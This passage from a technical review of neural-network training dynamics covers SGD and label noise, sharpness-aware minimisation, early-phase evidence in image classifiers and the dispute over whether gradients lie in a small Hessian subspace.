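In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) report that sign descent and related methods escape saddles more easily than gradient descent in diagonal linear networks. Gradient descent would need learning rates that are unrealistically large for fine-tuning, which they offer as one reason why Adam often does better in fine-tuning. Early alignment can still occur with such an optimiser, since Hang and colleagues observed it at γ = 1 with AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. However, gradient flow's growth laws cannot be used to predict how long alignment takes with these optimisers.

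### Noise from batches and labels

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. Near zero, each example's gradient contains the same small factors as the average gradient, so the noise is also small and does little to move the weights off a saddle there.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, calculate this noise for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. They assume that the layers stay balanced and that the network's singular directions match the target's. Let w be the strength of one direction in the network's output and s its final value. In their continuous model of SGD, the variance that noise adds to w per unit of time is

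D = (η/B)·L²·(2(s − w)² + σ²)·w^(4−4/L),

where η is the learning rate, B the batch size, L the depth and σ² the variance of any random noise in the targets. Without target noise, D is zero both at w = 0 and at w = s. It peaks at w = s/2 for two layers and at 0.6s for four, so the noise along a direction is greatest while the network is learning it.

In their simulations, SGD learned the singular values in the same order as gradient descent, from largest to smallest, but more slowly. The continuous model reproduced the order better than the timing. In one comparison, it learned every direction within about 30 units of time, while actual SGD took about 200.

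When the targets are noisy, D no longer vanishes at w = s, so the strength w keeps fluctuating around its final value with a variance of about (η/B)·(L/2)·σ²·s^(2−2/L). With two layers, s = 1, η = 0.01, B = 10 and σ² = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.01.

#### Shrinking weights after a large start

Target noise can have a larger effect when training starts in the lazy regime. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a wide network with one output that starts from weights of ordinary size. Each training step adds a new random error of +σ or −σ to the target.

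Let e be the network's error on the current example x, including this random part. A step changes a neuron's input weights from w to w − ηeax and its output weight from a to a − ηe(w·x). The terms proportional to η cancel in the difference ‖w‖² − a², which therefore changes by

η²e²(a²‖x‖² − (w·x)²).

Gradient flow conserves ‖w‖² − a² because its steps are infinitely small. Finite steps usually reduce this quantity here, because in a wide network the output weights start much smaller than the input weights. The random errors keep e away from zero even after the network has fitted the data, so the output weights keep oscillating and the input weights slowly shrink.

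The theorem shows that every neuron leaves the lazy regime within O(√(log m)/(σ²η²√m)) steps. A neuron counts as having left once its weights move by more than 1/√m, which is a small distance in a wide network. Once all weights have shrunk to about √η, the neurons align with the target as they would after a small initialisation. The proof does not fully connect these two phases, because it shows that the weights shrink this far only in a model that replaces the label noise with an artificial oscillation of the output weights, whereas it analyses alignment under ordinary gradient descent.

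The complete sequence did appear in simulations. In a convolutional network trained on 64 images from CIFAR-10, random label errors also noticeably reduced the norm of the first layer, and the loss no longer followed that of the network's linear approximation. Noise can therefore bring a network that starts with large weights into the small-weight regime, though it barely affects the learning order of a network already in that regime.

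### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Learning in stages can also come from the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Before each step, it moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analyse a two-layer diagonal linear network that classifies a single example with positive features μ₁ < … < μ_d. Both layers start with the same positive weights and remain equal. In a suitable unit of time, the network's coefficient for feature j grows at the relative rate

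2μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/n),

where n is √2 times the length of the vector with components μⱼwⱼ, so it increases with the weights. Ordinary gradient descent corresponds to ρ = 0, and the largest feature then always grows fastest. Under SAM, the fastest-growing feature is the one closest in size to n/(2ρ). For ρ = 1, the rates are as follows.

| Feature size | Gradient descent | SAM, n = 4 | SAM, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
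| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |

At intermediate starting scales, weak features have the advantage at first, and strong features gain it as the weights grow. The loss stays on a plateau until the strong features take over, then drops. The loss curve looks like an escape from a saddle, but the features are learned in the reverse of their order under gradient descent. If the loss goes to zero and the coefficients converge in direction, their final direction is the same as under gradient descent, so the difference in order can't be seen from the final solution alone.

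If every weight starts below ρμ₁/(√2·‖μ‖), all coefficients shrink to zero. For the features in the table, this threshold is about 0.13. The perturbation has a fixed length, so it becomes large relative to the weights as δ goes to zero, and the network fails to train in the small-initialisation limit.

Moon and colleagues found similar behaviour with several examples and finite steps. In convolutional networks trained on MNIST, SAM also put relatively more emphasis on weak background pixels than gradient descent did.

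### Evidence for an early phase in image classifiers

Zhou, Yang and colleagues looked for a distinct early phase in practical networks in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025). They trained two copies each of the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Both copies had the same start and the same gradient noise, but at one step they added a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ to the weights of one copy.

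Perturbing the weights early in training led two copies of the network to make different predictions, with a region of high loss between their weights. Later perturbations had far less effect. This drop in sensitivity came at about step 2,500 for VGG-16 and between steps 100 and 500 for ResNet-20. The tangent kernel also changed direction substantially during the early phase, then stayed within a narrow cone.

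The kernel measurements resemble silent alignment, although the kernel continued to change inside the cone. The sensitivity to perturbations is harder to reconcile with early alignment, which tends to reduce small differences between weight vectors. The experiment used a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, which is far from gradient flow. The results are evidence that behaviour changes early in training, but they do not support a specific explanation based on small weights.

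### The tiny-subspace dispute

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that after a short period of training, the gradient lies mostly in the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Here k is the number of classes, which is ten for MNIST and CIFAR-10. This subspace changed little after about the first hundred steps. They tentatively concluded that learning may happen mostly inside it.

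*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), however, reports a direct test with the opposite result. After initial training with ordinary SGD, restricting updates to the top subspace stopped the loss from falling, while removing the top subspace from the updates left the fall in loss unchanged. Training without the top directions from the start often matched the accuracy of SGD but frequently diverged at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two parts of the update separately and similarly found that the part in the top subspace mainly affected stability, while the rest mainly determined how fast the loss fell.

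A loss with one steep and one shallow direction, ½(400x² + y²), shows how both observations can be true. Suppose y is still 1 and batch noise keeps x at around 0.02. The gradient is (8, 1), so 98% of its squared length lies along x, but x contributes only 14% of the loss. Steps along x only counteract the noise, so lasting progress has to come from steps along y. Without noise, x would quickly fall to zero and the gradient would point along y. A direction can therefore hold most of the gradient without accounting for most of the learning.

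Training can still succeed in a restricted space if the directions are chosen differently. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examines how the final weights respond to small changes in the initial ones. Training succeeded when restricted to about 300 directions in which it shrinks these changes, or about 1,000 in which it amplifies them. When restricted to directions in which it leaves the changes almost unaltered, it needed about 4,000 to succeed.

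The few directions in small-initialisation theory differ from the top Hessian directions. For the model abx with target y = sx, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalue s along a = −b and −s along a = b. The weights escape along a = b, which has the lowest eigenvalue, so training confined to the top direction would never leave the saddle.
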